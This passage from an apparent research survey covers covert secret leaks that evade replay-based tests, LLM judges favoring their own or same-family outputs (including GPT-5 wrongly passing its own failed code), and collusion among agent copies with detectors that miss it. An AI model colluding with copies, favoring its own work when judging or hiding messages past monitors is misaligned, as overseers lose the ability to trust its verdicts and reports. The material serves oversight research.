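The leaks that the test misses are a serious threat to small secrets but a much smaller threat to model weights. The fastest undetected leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.03 bits per token, or about 2,100 bits over 250 answers, which is enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. At that rate, leaking the model's 30 billion weights at 16 bits each would take about 16 trillion tokens.

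Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 scheme would label dangerous. This rule flagged at least 98% of the honest sequences for every model and none of the attacks with a secret seed. The attacks used words that the model rated highly, so the scheme labelled them suspicious at most. In honest answers, the noise sometimes selects an improbable word, and a disagreement there can count as dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair because the earlier scheme was never meant to treat one dangerous token as proof of an attack, but it shows that a provider needs a sound way to combine the evidence.

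The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving system remain like those in the honest sample. If users started asking for much longer answers, for example, more answers would contain a mismatch by chance, and the provider would have to collect a new sample. If the attacker was already active when the original sample was collected, the leak would count as normal in the test.

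### What a replay cannot detect

Replay verification requires the provider's cooperation for ordinary use at temperatures above 0, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. Outsiders can't replay a closed model at all, although its provider can check its own servers.

Some methods that speed up generation also complicate the replay. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The server would have to record how it chose each token so that the verifier could follow the same steps. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a way to do this but did not test it.

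More fundamentally, a replay checks only the sampler, so it can't show whether the model intends to hide a message. If a model assigns high probability to words that carry a message, correct sampling will produce those words, and the replay will reproduce them. The same is true if a user asks the model to hide something in its answer.

The fine-tuned models in the previous section, which leaked secrets from their prompts, would therefore pass a replay that used their own weights. A verifier with a copy of the original model would probably find many mismatches, as Token-DiFR does with quantized models. But harmless fine-tuning would also cause mismatches, so this check has the same problem as perplexity.

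## When copies of a model favor each other

A copy of a model that recognizes another copy's writing might treat it leniently, even if neither copy hides a message or tampers with a sampler. Researchers have mostly studied this with models that act as judges. Developers often have a language model compare answers from several models, to rank the models or to produce training feedback, and the judge's own answers are sometimes among them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers it didn't write.

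Judges may favor their own text because they recognize it, or because they favor any text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. The difference matters for collusion, because a judge that favors text only for its predictability would favor an unrelated model that wrote the same way just as much.

### The case for self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used 2,000 news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarized the articles, which also came with human summaries. Each model then read pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of them its own. In one test it chose the better summary, and in another it chose the one it had written. Its score in each test was the average probability it gave to its own summary. The researchers averaged over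 both orders because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. The models also favored their own summaries. Quality explains part of this preference, since human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. But GPT-4 favored its own summaries much more strongly than the raters did.

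In their main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognize their own. This raised recognition accuracy above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

Several checks support a causal reading. Judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average score of 0.46 against the original models' summaries, where 0.5 is neutral. This suggests that better summaries do not explain why recognition and self-preference rose together. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of summaries. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference, so fine-tuning seemed to raise self-preference only through recognition.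 When the researchers swapped the labels on XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on Llama 2 or on the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove causation. The fine-tuning taught models to choose their own summary when asked a question about two summaries. The models could keep doing this when asked about quality, even if self-recognition has little effect on the judgments of models that were not fine-tuned.

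### The case for familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They measure bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

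GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5% when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is its bias, the highest of the eight judges. Three of the others had a negative bias, meaning they undervalued their own answers. GPT-4's figure may overstate its bias, because people preferred its answer in 88% of these comparisons, and some of the remaining votes may reflect unusual tastes rather than a better rival answer.

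Wataoka and colleagues tried to explain the bias by computing each answer's perplexity under the judge, given the user's prompt. Four of the six judges they could test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This suggests that a judge can favor its own answers without recognizing them, and that its vote works somewhat like the log-likelihood test of 2019. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so their explanation is untested on that model.

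*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the familiarity account. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers in 9,312 trials. No judge saw its own answers, but some came from other models in its family. The researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers, because comparing how each judge treated different families was misleading. The Qwen judge, for example, looked strongly biased by that measure mainly because the Qwen answers were good. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges.

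Answers from the judge's own family had an average surprise of 0.69 nats per token under that judge, compared with 1.38 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They treat the figure as descriptive, because low surprise could go along with some other shared trait that the judge favors.

Perplexity explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of pairs with one English and one Chinese answer, reports a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge favored English answers even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

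### Testing both accounts on objective criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had language models judge whether outputs met specific criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. A program could check many of these verdicts. For the criteria that an output failed, they measured how often the judge said the output had passed. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

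On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, 20 times the rate for programs by unrelated models (1.9%). Part of this gap could arise because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a strong rival had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program, depending on the rival.

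Pombal and colleagues then used nine open models to test the two explanations. They sorted all the outputs by perplexity under each judge and calculated the ratio within the lowest quarter. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by its answers.

| Benchmark | Ratio, lowest-perplexity quarter | Ratio, own outputs recognized | Ratio, own outputs not recognized |
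|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratios in the first column would be close to 1. The programming ratio is well above 1, while the other two are close to it. Even the programming ratio is not decisive, because outputs within the same quarter still differ in perplexity, and the judge's own outputs may be at the lower end.

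The last two columns favor recognition, again mostly in programming. On IFEval, the difference is within the margin of error. The programming gap may also have another cause. Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim the texts they rate highest as their own, so a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one might both pass it and claim it, without its belief about authorship affecting the verdict.

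### What a label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used material that no model had written, to separate the effect of beliefs about authorship from the effect of the text itself. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale.

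Without labels, seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This is weak evidence against either account in ordinary judging, because all the selected sentences came from the same list. The judges had no writing style of their own to recognize, and the selections probably differed little in perplexity.

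The researchers next labelled selections of matched quality as "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the latter, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the former. Labelling research proposals as the judge's own raised their overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores.

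Naming an author can therefore change a judge's verdict when differences in perplexity cannot explain the change. This doesn't show that judges infer authorship without being told. The effect may also depend on the wording or the task. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference.

### How much of the bias concerns the self

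A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, while keeping the opposing answer the same. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as for its own answer, its votes show no special preference for itself.

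Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and the results of about half the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some of the results. A negative number in the last column means that the judge favored other models' inferior answers more than its own.

| Task | Judge | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over the baseline (points) |
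|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | +23 |
| MATH-500 problems | Qwen2.5 72B | 54% | +20 |
| MATH-500 problems | Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | −2 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | GPT-4 | 49% | −18 |
| XSUM summaries | GPT-4 | 47% | −23 |

The last two rows repeat the setting in which Panickssery and colleagues first reported the bias. In these rows, GPT-4 showed no special preference for its own inferior summaries. The fine-tuned models weren't tested here, so the linear relationship could still hold when training makes recognition much stronger. The rows also cover only 59 and 104 pairs, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better.

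A judge that recognizes its own answer, or that favors low perplexity, should choose its own answer more often than another model's. In the control, the average difference was small, which leaves little for either account to explain. But seven of the 11 judges kept a significant self-preference on MMLU, and larger models tended to keep more of it. The replacement answers could also come from models related to the judge, in which case the control would hide a preference for the whole model family.

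### Replacing two words

If a judge recognizes its own answer by style, a small change in wording might reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Each model chose an option and explained why, then compared its answer with another model's in cases where exactly one was correct. Before the comparison, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

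The table shows how accurate four of the nine judges were in cases where their own answers were wrong. Higher accuracy means less harmful self-preference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, two words replaced | Self-recognition, original | Self-recognition, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
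| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose by three to seven points, but three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons and found no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers. The rewording affected a judge's votes much more when the altered answer was its own.

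Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition. Mistral doesn't fit this explanation well, because it seldom recognized its own answers to begin with but improved the most. Familiarity could also explain the improvement. DetectGPT depends on small rewrites making a model's own text more surprising to it, so replacing two words may have made a judge that favors less surprising text less likely to choose its own answer.

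A second experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. The judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, which should have put both answers in the judge's own style and made the competitor's less surprising to it. Self-preference and recognition both increased. Mahbub and Feng suggest that, once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose conclusion it agreed with. A judge that answers a question wrongly will often make the same mistake when judging, and rewording can't remove a preference based on the answer's conclusion.

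Synonym replacement can also lower a judge's accuracy. When the researchers included cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to the same kind of questions. The original bias was below the baseline for two small judges but 6.5 points above it for Llama 4 Scout. Some of the bias that synonyms reduce may therefore be ordinary uncertainty.

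### From bias to collusion

A judge's self-preference can help a copy of the same model even if the copy doesn't expect leniency and the judge doesn't want it to succeed. Collusion requires agents to coordinate toward a shared end, such as by agreeing to approve each other's faulty work. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, distinguishes attempts to collude from their effects. It measures how far a group's behavior departs from its assigned objective, and it allows for cases in which agents try to collude but barely change the outcome.

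Recognition could help copies coordinate by letting them identify each other without an agreed signal. The strongest models of late 2026 can already tell which developer's model wrote many texts, though they can rarely name the exact model. But knowing that the other party is a copy does not reliably lead to cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly raised or lowered its cooperation, depending on the setting.

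The outcome alone often doesn't show whether agents were biased or colluding. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents judged each other's work over ten rounds without being told to collude. Of the 229 episodes labelled as collusion, only two contained written reasoning about colluding. The paper leaves open whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly.

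### Detecting collusion from the outside

Agents from different companies may work together on a shared platform, where no overseer can inspect all the models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this setting that uses only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. It would check, for example, whether an agent's messages predict the outcome across repeated runs, and whether that link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. The planned test lets the colluders revise their code after each round to avoid the detector.

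In the August 2026 paper, Ghanem states that all the numbers in the results tables are placeholders for future experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

The paper does apply the relative-entropy limit on finding hidden messages to agents' behavior. If α is the false-positive rate and ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behavior, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

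With ε at 0.005 nats for one decision, no test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than five percentage points. But relative entropy adds up over independent decisions, so after 100 of them it would be 0.5 nats and the limit would rise to 50 points. Collusion spread over many sessions is therefore hardest to catch with a detector that starts afresh in each one, a weakness that Ghanem also identifies.

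Measurements from a related setting suggest that public messages may contain little evidence of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to push for an unfair option. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A detector given every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

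Reading the agents' activations gave much better results at first, but mostly because the probes detected the instructions to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused to follow them. A published probe that had seemed nearly perfect could not tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the agents' context. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 without the instructions, but it still caught only 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

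An overseer with internal access can compare the activations of copies directly because they use the same coordinates. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses this comparison to look for concepts that two agents share but the rest of the group does not. The method needs no labelled examples of collusion, but it assumes that all the agents are copies of one model with the same role.

### What likelihood could tell an overseer

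An overseer who can run the judge's model could measure how likely each answer is under that model before the judge votes. A large difference between the answers would suggest that familiarity might influence the vote. The overseer could then send the comparison to an unrelated judge, or give the first judge's vote less weight, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest. The overseer could also use likelihood to detect a crude code in the agents' messages, with the same limits as any other search for hidden messages.

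Likelihood is much less informative about the verdict itself. Suppose a judge's model ordinarily gives a copy's wrong answer a 70% chance of winning. A vote for that answer has a surprise of only 0.36 nats, so it looks normal, and a replay with the right seed would reproduce it. If copies favor each other by default, the favoritism is part of the model's ordinary output, and a detector that looks for departures from that output will miss it.

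An unrelated model may give the same vote a much lower probability. That would show that the two judges disagree, but not whether the first is biased or colluding, since either could cast the same vote. To find out, an overseer would have to change what the copies know or can say to each other, for example by swapping the author labels or closing a private channel, and see whether the votes change.
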